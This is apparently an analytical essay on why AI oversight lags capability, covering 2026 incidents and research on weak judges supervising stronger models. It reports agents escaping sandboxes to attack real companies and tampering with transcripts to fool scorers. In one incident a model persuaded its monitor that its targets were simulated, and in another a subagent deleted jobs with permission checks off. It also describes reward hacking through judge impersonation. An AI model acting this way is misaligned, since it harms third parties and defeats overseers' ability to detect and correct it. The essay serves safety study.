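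The best-known account from inside a company comes from Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team for controlling superhuman AI. In 2023 OpenAI promised the new team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *Two Anthropics* recounts that Amodei reportedly told Fortune that Anthropic struggles to balance its safety mission with commercial pressure. The two describe a similar tension, although Leike had left in protest and Amodei was speaking for the company. Neither was talking about monitors in particular.

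### Models in use before their safeguards

Competitive pressure also applies inside a company, because staff want to use the new model for their own work as soon as it exists. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, and a colleague, Sam Manning, briefed reporters on 29 September 2026 (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Chan said that models inside AI companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan thought that switching off cyber safeguards and doing too little red-teaming might have contributed to some of the summer's incidents, but did not say which. Chan also called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable". Manning added that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to cover their tracks and alter the transcripts of their reasoning.

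Chan and Manning don't work at the companies they were describing. The day before the briefing, they published a paper with co-authors including Pachocki and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. That paper is about AI speeding up its own development, and co-writing it doesn't mean that Pachocki or Clark agrees with the remarks.

The companies have confirmed part of what Chan said. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" in the test during which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic acknowledged that both its usual safety monitoring and its classifiers had been off during its hacking tests. Leaving the blocking classifiers off made sense, because a classifier that stops every attack would make a model look less capable at hacking than it is. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that observes without blocking. The usual misuse monitor might have flagged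 every run of a hacking test, so Anthropic would have needed one that looked for escapes, like the classifier it built afterwards. The public record doesn't show whether anyone had proposed such a monitor earlier and been overruled.

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is a more mixed example. Before letting staff use the model widely as an agent, Anthropic carried out a 24-hour alignment review. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) describes the review as new, so Anthropic had added a check rather than shortened an existing one. But Anthropic also acknowledged that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use, and that long tasks were hard to test in 24 hours. A company can find rare behaviour by running thousands of tasks in parallel for a day, but it can't fit a three-day task into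 that time.

Incentives may explain why the review lasted a day and not two weeks, since each extra day would have kept Anthropic's best model from its own researchers. Anthropic hasn't given that as the reason. The short review makes the monitors more important, because they have to catch what a day of testing cannot. There are also few formal rules on internal use. Calvin objects that a second, weaker safety framework Anthropic adopted has no binding provisions on it, and Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defends this too as flexibility. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, does list internal deployment as a separate stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring.

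### Harm that falls on others

Suppose a better monitor costs c a year and lowers the yearly chance of an accident by Δp. If the accident would do harm L, and the company would bear a share s of it, the monitor pays for itself when

s × Δp × L > c.

A monitor that costs $5 million and lowers the chance of a $200 million accident by five percentage points prevents $10 million of expected harm, so it is worth having. But a company that would bear only 40% of that harm would save $4 million, less than the monitor costs, and would turn it down on financial grounds. The company would buy the monitor if it bore more than 50% of the harm.

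The incidents of 2026 show that s is often below 1. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and a second company, and Anthropic's broke into three, and the victims had to investigate attacks they had no part in causing. But s may be greater than 1 in some cases, because a break-in that does modest damage can delay the developer's work by weeks, lead to a public investigation and damage customers' trust. The incentive is probably weakest for harm that outsiders can't trace to its source, or that is too large for the company to pay for.

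### Incentives that reward good checks

A monitor can also be part of what a company sells. For example, a better classifier in Claude Code's auto mode lets Anthropic offer more autonomy with fewer interruptions, so users notice the improvement as they would notice a better model. Business customers have similar reasons to pay for agents that stay within their instructions. But customers have much more reason to pay for a monitor that protects them than for one that protects strangers or looks for sabotage of the developer's own research.

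A company can see some of the value of monitoring, because a monitor records what it catches, though not what it misses. Amodei says that Anthropic has seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons, and he gives its strict biological filters as an example of a safety measure that cost the company commercially. He also lists the delay to Mythos, which Anthropic at first limited to selected cyber defenders. Mowshowitz agrees that the listed measures were expensive, but thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them. Anthropic has also kept Model 2 for internal use, but this is weak evidence of restraint, because Mowshowitz can think of several other good reasons for it, including that the model is too specialised to sell.

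A company can also make monitoring easier to measure, which brings it closer to the product work it competes with. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets 1 January 2027 as the target for internal red-teaming that outperforms the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme. A public date makes a missed target easy to see, but it doesn't guarantee a good monitor, because a team can meet a target by choosing an easy test.

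OpenAI has given up the most development time. In August 2026 it said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release while it strengthened and red-teamed its research systems. Constantin reports that OpenAI's largest planned training run also remained on hold, while Anthropic saw no need to slow down. Gioino notes that OpenAI disclosed another escape in late September and paused training again. OpenAI did this without waiting for its rivals, which counts against the claim that competition makes it impossible for one company to slow down.

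The timing still fits the idea that companies respond to what they can see. The July break-in at Hugging Face was one trigger for the August pause, and another escape preceded the one in September. But internal tests also triggered the August pause. On 7 August, the unreleased Astra model performed so strongly in them that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in the company's own framework. That result, measured against a threshold written in advance, helped to stop training before the model had harmed anyone.

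## What do incident reports show about checks that lagged?

Five incidents made public in the summer of 2026 were reported in enough detail to show which checks were running when something went wrong. Three involved Anthropic's own operations, one happened at OpenAI and one at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In every case, the check most likely to detect the problem was off, did not cover that activity or did not exist yet. None of the reports describes a monitor that checked a harmful action and let it pass, although Anthropic later found that one of its monitors probably would have.

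### Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers

In May 2025 Anthropic began releasing models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The system also logged what the classifiers flagged so that staff could review it. Contractors who rate and test Claude's answers had to pass vetting by the outside vendors that supplied them. But according to The Next Web, Anthropic later judged that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about.

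One setting, intended only for internal use, turned off the classifiers' blocking and logging for all traffic through the contractors' platforms. Until April 2026, roughly 50,000 people had about 133 million exchanges with Claude without these classifiers. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations, not just rate a fixed set of answers.

The gap lasted about eleven months. Neither The Next Web nor rud.is reports what led Anthropic to find it, but the missing logs help explain why finding it took so long. A log with no flags looks the same whether nobody has asked about weapons or the classifier is off. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also missed the gap because it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

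Anthropic later ran a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 5 over the stored conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming conversations, chosen at random. They found a handful that could have served either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, but no clearly concerning misuse.

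This is more reassuring about the 62 than about the red-teaming. If 30 random conversations out of 378 contain no misuse, the full set could still plausibly include about 35 that do. That matters because Anthropic thinks that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and serious help with a weapon would take weeks of repeated use. But the 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,700 each, so short conversations don't rule out someone coming back many times. Reviewing each conversation separately could miss a project spread over dozens of them.

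### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to test how well its models could exploit security flaws. The agents ran in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other, and a general security tool watched the research network. OpenAI deliberately left off the classifiers that stop its released models from hacking. It used chain-of-thought monitors on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but did not run them on these evaluations, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

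Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated what the agents did. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents discovered a way to leave messages for each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Many of these agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that would score them. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how that program worked. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

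OpenAI had several chances to notice before it connected its agents to the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI saw | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders responsible for incident response did not learn how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and the message board, and advised that the run need not stop |
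| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a software service that the agents had compromised | Staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known weaknesses, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July |

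The agents regained internet access on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. The alert that led OpenAI to the cause came eight days after the break-in and 22 days after the first alert about the same kind of behaviour. Hugging Face had already detected and announced the attack by then.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. Missing a warning and failing to act on it are different failures. In May, information did not reach the people who could have used it. In June, responders found the message board and knew which test was behind it, but let the test continue. On 5 July they reacted strongly but treated the problem largely as a software flaw, and the agents found another flaw within three days.

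According to OpenAI, the chain-of-thought monitors it now uses would have warned its security staff over a day ahead of the break-in. The claim is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined anyway, partly to help their "peers". However, OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors' recall for this behaviour, so testing them on the same incident may overstate how well they work. The claim also assumes that someone would have acted on the alert, but on 27 June the test went on even though staff had two weeks' warning.

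Testing the agents without the safeguards made an attack more likely as well as harder to detect. When OpenAI later tested its models on ExploitGym with the system prompt and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, their tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold.

The independent investigation focused on 7 to 13 July and did not examine how OpenAI had handled the incident, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

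### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills by asking them to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden information. It watched some high-risk evaluations live, but the usual classifiers were off and most transcripts were only sampled afterwards. The main remaining safeguard was the test environment, which was supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense".

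That layer failed because Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, misunderstood each other about the set-up, and the environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what followed in six runs:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Over four runs it extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
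- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software, which 15 real systems installed. It then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
- An internal research model broke into another company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had found all three incidents by 24 July. The earliest dated from April, about three months earlier. Anthropic at first reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the incident.

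The review itself was incomplete because it relied on an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set in which models also had internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked real systems in January. The attack had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

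Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the remaining 9.2 million more closely. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

How much credit Anthropic deserves for finding the incidents is disputed. It reviewed its records although no victim had complained, and it published the results within a week. But in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Both points are fair, because the review worked well once it had started, but Anthropic started it only because of another company's accident.

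The usual sampling would probably have missed these incidents. According to rud.is, Anthropic's offline monitors read only 0.2% of this kind of traffic. If they pick whole runs at random, the chance of reading at least one of the six was about 1.2%. An offline monitor would also have been too late for the malicious software, which was public for less than an hour.

The models worked for between 10 and 34 hours in each run, so even a slow live monitor could have intervened. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, told Fortune (2026) that the apparent lack of real-time monitoring was concerning, but welcomed the review and the quick disclosure.

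### The AI Security Institute's test

AISI's *Incident Report* covers a test in which AISI deliberately gave agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers. A sandbox separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and a general security monitor watched the network, but no monitor was designed to follow the test itself while it ran.

AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm, but it thought that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented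 it.

On 28 July the security monitor detected data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. The unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July, so it lasted about three days.

The monitor reacted to an unusual route for network traffic, which was a side effect of the agent's behaviour. Staff discovered the fake identities and malicious code only when they investigated. If the agent had done the same things over an ordinary connection, this alert might never have come.

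AISI's explanation of its own mistake is the clearest description of lag in the five reports. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The assumption behind its safeguards no longer held for more capable models, even though the safeguards themselves had not deteriorated.

### The agent that deleted jobs

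Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also describes the deleted jobs mentioned earlier. Anthropic had permission checks and offline monitors for its staff's agents, but neither applied to the agent that deleted the jobs.

Anthropic did not log one employee's use of AI. That employee had given an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start subagents with their permission checks turned off, and one of the subagents deleted the jobs.

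People found out from the deletion itself. According to rud.is, offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters when Anthropic published the report. The account doesn't include when the deletion happened or how quickly people noticed it. The damage also can't show how long agents had been running this way without causing any.

Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake. If so, the incident falls outside the main threat covered by Anthropic's misalignment rating, which is about intentional harm and excludes honest mistakes. Zvi criticises this boundary and argues that most of what happened at OpenAI was also incidental harm. The distinction is hard to use in monitoring, because a deleted job looks the same whatever the agent intended.

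### What kind of lag was it?

A check can lag in age, capability, coverage or scope. The table sorts the five incidents by what chiefly let each go undetected.

| Incident | Kind of lag | What revealed it | Time before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological-weapons classifiers | Coverage | Not clear from published accounts | About 11 months |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Coverage, and failure to act on alerts | Security alert about credentials | 8 days after the break-in, nearly 8 weeks after the first sighting of similar behaviour |
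| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | Coverage and scope | Review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Up to 7 months |
| AISI's test | Scope | Security alert about outgoing data | 3 days |
| Deleted jobs at Anthropic | Coverage | The damage | Unknown |

Gaps in coverage helped cause four of the five cases. In the hacking tests, Anthropic and AISI needed a monitor that could tell an attack on a practice target from an attack on a real company.

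An old or weak monitoring model was not the main cause of any of the five incidents. Even if OpenAI had upgraded its chain-of-thought monitors the day before the attack, they would not have been running on ExploitGym. An upgrade would also not have helped in Anthropic's incidents involving its biological classifiers and its unlogged employee.

The models' growing capability also played a part. OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox by finding and combining previously unknown security flaws. A weaker model would probably have stayed in the sandbox, and the lack of a monitor would have done no visible harm. Coverage that was adequate for one generation of models can therefore become inadequate for the next without anyone changing it.

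OpenAI's case also shows a failure that the four kinds leave out. On 27 June the security tool raised an alert and people understood much of what it meant, but they didn't stop the test. The earlier formula gave the probability that a person sees a harmful action. Preventing harm takes one more step:

P(stopped) = P(seen) × P(someone acts in time, once it is seen).

If a company acts in time on one warning in four, even a monitor that catches everything will stop only a quarter of the harm. OpenAI has since changed its rules on who can stop a run and when.

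No AI monitor reading the model's work raised the first alarm in any of the four incidents whose discovery is documented. Two were discovered through conventional network security, one through a search of old records, and one through the damage it caused. This is what one would expect if the AI monitors were not running. It also means that these incidents provide almost no direct evidence of how well such monitors perform when they are running.

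### Did a model outwit any of the checks?

OpenAI's sandbox is the clearest example of a model defeating a safeguard, but a sandbox is a barrier and doesn't have to interpret what an agent is doing. What the agents did to their own records is more useful for learning whether monitors were fooled.

Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents managed to make some recorded actions differ from the real ones, always on a small scale. A monitor that relied on those transcripts would have received some false entries.

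In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not people. They believed that a model would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task honestly. Hundreds of agents tried to get past this check, but OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include it. The agents also seemed uninterested in changing their chains of thought, where they described their plans openly. A monitor that read only actions might have missed some of this tampering, while one that also read the reasoning would probably have caught it.

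OpenAI later found that severe unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during an earlier training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. It had monitors on many of its most advanced training runs at the time, but it is unclear from its August post whether this run was one of them. If it was, the monitors either missed the behaviour or flagged it without effect, which would make this the first case here of a check that was running and failed.

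The strongest evidence that missing checks were not the only problem is a test Anthropic published in September. It examined whether the company's existing checks would have caught the first three incidents if they had been running. The test's offline monitor ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

| Check | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode classifier: share of actions it would have blocked | 66% | 55% | 7% |
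| Offline monitor: share of actions flagged | About 1% | About 50% | Incident flagged, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm |
| Offline monitor without the chain of thought | About 50% | Not given | None |

Anthropic concluded that the offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were a simulation, and the monitor treated this claim as true. When the researchers showed the monitor the same actions without the chain of thought, it flagged about half of them.

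This result also undermines Anthropic's argument that a monitor needs to catch only one step in a long attack. That argument assumes that the monitor's misses are independent, but here the same false claim appeared throughout the transcript, so if it caused the monitor to miss one step, it was likely to cause a miss at the next.

It is less clear that Mythos 5 got past the monitor by being the stronger model. The monitor ran on Opus 4.8 throughout, and its flag rate rose from 1% to 50% when the text it received changed, so Opus 4.8 could recognise much of the danger. Anthropic also found no attempt by Mythos 5 to conceal its actions. Mythos 5 appears to have been justifying the attack to itself, and the monitor accepted the justification.

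Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 usually continued the attack even when researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. Tests of its internal activations weakly suggested that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. These findings don't prove deliberate deception, but they make the chain of thought unreliable evidence of the model's internal state.

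People made a similar mistake at first. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation. In September, the company said it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. The text that persuaded the monitor could therefore also persuade human reviewers reading a flagged transcript.

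Removing the chain of thought from the monitor's input does not always help. For the internal research model, it made detection worse, because the actions alone looked like a normal exercise and the monitor flagged none of them. The auto mode classifier, which never receives the chain of thought and has instructions to allow this kind of exercise, also blocked only 7% of that model's actions. Neither monitor had information about which targets were real, and a more capable model might not have been able to work that out either.

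Anthropic also reports that its cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents. This is weak evidence that they can recognise an escape. They reacted within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise, so they would have stopped legitimate tests too. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the same behaviour, but the company built them after the incidents and with those cases in mind.

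A larger set of cases gives some support to the view that models rarely defeat monitors. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* had collected 44 cases by June 2026 in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and was deceptive in some way, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent in the collection effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs.

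### Failures that leave no report

All of this evidence is biased toward cases where a check was missing, rather than cases where a monitor read a harmful action and approved it. When a check is missing, someone may still notice the damage, receive a tip or find the gap in an audit, but a monitor's approval gives people a reason not to look again.

A simple calculation shows how much this could distort the picture. Let f be the true share of failures in which a monitor was running and the model fooled it. Let k be the chance that such a failure becomes public, relative to the chance for a failure in which no suitable check was running. The share of fooled monitors among published failures is then

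fk ÷ (fk + 1 − f).

Suppose that half of all failures involve a fooled monitor, but that these failures are only a fifth as likely as others to become public. Fooled monitors would then be involved in about 17% of published failures, and a set of five published failures would include none of them about 40% of the time. If both kinds were equally likely to become public, that would happen only about 3% of the time. These values are invented, but they show that five reports without a fooled monitor can't establish that fooled monitors are rare.

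The choice of incidents adds another bias. Three of the five happened during hacking tests, in which developers deliberately turn off safeguards and push models to break into systems. These tests are likely to produce spectacular failures with no monitor present. In ordinary use, more checks are running and harmful actions may be less obvious, so a larger share of failures could involve monitors that missed something.

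Searching old records can partly correct for this, because it doesn't require a monitor to have flagged anything at the time. The most substantial attempt is Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts. The first pass looked for traces such as web addresses, which appear whether or not the model claims to be in a simulation. Claude did the second pass and could in principle have been persuaded in the same way as the offline monitor, but it still identified the Mythos 5 incident, which the monitor would probably have missed.

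The search was designed to find models that had reached the internet. Its first pass could have missed the transcript of an agent that quietly weakened research or inserted a flaw into the company's own code without going online.

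## Can a weaker model supervise the training of a stronger one?

The incidents of 2026 provide little evidence of how well weak checks work, because suitable checks were mostly absent. Since 2023, researchers have run experiments on a related question, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one's training by labelling examples for it or grading its answers. The strong model usually ends up performing better than its supervisor but worse than it would with correct labels. If it trains for a long time against a weak judge, it can also learn to get wrong answers approved.

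AI companies face this problem because much of a chatbot's training depends on human ratings. Raters compare answers, and the company trains the model to produce the kind that people prefer. This works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, people may not be able to tell whether the code follows their instructions or is safe to run.

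### The 2023 experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a stand-in for this situation at OpenAI. A small model took the place of the human supervisor, and a large one took the place of the superhuman model. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and their training computing ranged over a factor of about ten million. The experiment had three steps:

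1. The researchers trained a small model on correct labels and measured its accuracy, the weak score. The small model then labelled a new set of examples.
2. They trained a large model on those labels, mistakes included, and measured its accuracy, the weak-to-strong score.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is then

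PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak score).

Suppose the small model scores 60%, the large model trained on its labels scores 78%, and the ceiling is 90%. The PGR is 18/30, or 0.6. If the large model had copied the small model exactly, it would have scored 60%, for a PGR of 0. A PGR can be high even when the improvement is small. If the small model scores 88% and the ceiling is 90%, a large model that reaches 89.2% also has a PGR of 0.6.

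Burns and colleagues tried using a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one on 22 language benchmarks, chess puzzles and reward modelling (predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer).

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | About half, for GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions |
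| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size | Training a chain of models of increasing size |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the task's text, without labels |

Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a strong model (the student) outperforms the weaker model (the supervisor) that labelled its training data. In OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), this happened in almost every setting. Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how much of the gap between the supervisor and a student trained on correct labels is closed. On the language tasks, the median PGR for the largest student and smallest supervisor rose from about 25% to nearly 80% with the confidence method, which trains the student to be more confident in its own answers even when they conflict with the supervisor's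 labels. With this method, GPT-4 supervised by a GPT-2-level model performed close to the level of GPT-3.5. In EleutherAI's follow-up, the confidence method was the only one tested that showed possible signs of a consistent benefit.

Results were worst for reward modelling, the task closest to how companies train chatbots. Burns and colleagues did not fully explain why, but one cause was that the student learned its supervisor's mistakes. When the supervisor was much smaller, the student's true accuracy rose early in training and then fell before it had gone through the data once. But stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by only about five percentage points, and a developer without correct labels couldn't identify the peak.

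Another likely cause is that the large model had not already learned a concept that matched the labels. That would explain why extra training on unlabelled text helped. People's preferences between two answers are also less clear-cut than whether a film review is positive.

### Why a student can outperform its teacher

The optimistic argument is that a strong model has probably already learned the relevant concepts in pretraining, when it processes a huge body of text. For example, a model that can write complicated code has probably also learned what distinguishes code that follows instructions from code that doesn't. The weaker model's labels then only have to indicate which task the stronger model should do, not teach it how.

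Suppose a small model labels film reviews as positive or negative and gets 20% wrong, with no pattern to its mistakes. Because no simple rule reproduces those mistakes, the simple rule that best fits the labels is to go by each review's true sentiment, which matches 80% of them. A stronger model that learns this rule from the labels can be right almost every time.

Two results from Burns and colleagues fit this account. On many language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correct examples in a prompt as after full training, so they needed little teaching. Larger students also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students, even though they had more capacity to do so.

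Later theory supports the account but limits it. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a student cannot outperform its teacher without suitable pretraining. In its analysis, the student improves at first, then levels off at a limit set by the teacher's bias.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) identifies another cause in a simple statistical model where teacher and student are equally capable. A limited number of labels doesn't give the student enough information to copy the teacher exactly. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited labels, plain training should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero, so more weak labels are not always better.

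The other argument for optimism is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. Models that solved 60–74% of the problems themselves were right 76–91% of the time when they judged whether a solution was correct. A judge that approved every solution would have been right about as often as the solver, so the difference reflects some ability to check.

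That advantage depends on what the judge has to check. A judge can prove that a program is wrong with one failed test, but cannot rule out sabotage with any single test.

Burns and colleagues also warn that their set-up may make the problem look too easy. Their large models were trained on text full of human-level answers, which already demonstrated the ability the researchers wanted to draw out. A superhuman ability might be harder to draw out, because no human text demonstrates it.

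### Mistakes that the student learns

Suppose the small model's mistakes in the film-review example have a pattern, such as getting every sarcastic review wrong. A student can now fit the labels perfectly by learning "true sentiment, but reversed for sarcasm", and it will repeat all of its teacher's mistakes. Human supervisors make many mistakes of this kind, such as favouring confident answers and overlooking faults they don't understand.

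A superhuman model would probably be good at predicting what people would say, because it was trained on so much of their writing. It could learn to predict the supervisor's judgment instead of the truth. Burns and colleagues think this failure was easier to avoid in their experiment, because a large model is unlikely to have learned what mistakes a smaller model makes.

One remedy is to discard the weak teacher's labels that are probably wrong. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a predictor on the teacher's internal states to estimate which labels are correct, and the student learns only from the labels the predictor trusts. Each student can then teach a larger one, and the gains build up along the chain. This should work best when the teacher's internal states differ between correct and incorrect labels, and it may do little about mistakes that produce the same internal states as correct answers.

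### Mistakes that both models share

A judge can correct a model only where the two disagree. If both make the same mistake, the judge approves it and training reinforces it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

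p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If the production model accepts 5% of 10,000 false claims and the judge accepts 10%, the number that both accept depends on how much their errors overlap. Both accept 50 if their errors are independent, about 180 if the errors have a correlation of 0.2, and 500 if the judge shares every one of the production model's errors.

A more accurate judge can do worse by this measure if its errors resemble the production model's more closely. Suppose the company replaces the judge with a newer model that accepts only 5% of false claims, but the correlation rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The judge and the production model now accept about 215 of the same false claims, more than before, although the new judge makes half as many errors.

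There is some evidence that correlations do rise in this way. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. They also tested nine judges on 39 models and found that every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge, for example, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test.

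*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judge models overestimate the accuracy of weaker models, because they mark a wrong answer as right when they would have given the same answer.

Goel and colleagues found that students gained more from weak labels when the two models were less alike, which is a reason to take the judge from a different developer. But pairing models from different families did little to reduce shared errors in Gorbett and colleagues' tests of 15 open models. When they used probes to read each model's verdict, the pairing lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, while the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly. Accuracy usually mattered more than family, so the newer judge in the example above is possible but probably not typical.

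Gorbett and colleagues can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The method misses shared errors when both models accept only the false claim, because their answers are consistent. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this method could confirm only 11%.

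### Learning to please the judge

In the experiments with labels, the weak model finishes labeling before the student starts training. In reinforcement learning, the judge grades each new answer and the model adjusts to the grades, so the model can learn to exploit any weakness in the judge.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. Its reward came from a judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged throughout. The model in training started slightly less accurate than the judge and quickly overtook it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

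The judge's approval kept rising, while the model's accuracy rose and then fell. The model had learned to declare problems flawed, write in an authoritative tone and insert comments that impersonated the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the model learned to exploit it sooner.

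A lagging judge in training may therefore do more damage than a lagging monitor. A monitor misses the problems it can't detect, but training against a judge that can't detect them either pushes the model towards producing them.

### Debate and critique

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to help a weak judge. Two copies of a strong model argue for different answers, and the judge picks a winner. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose, so the judge could rely on each copy to point out the other's mistakes.

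In early tests, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. It was less useful when everyone had the same information, as *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found in a broad test with AI judges.

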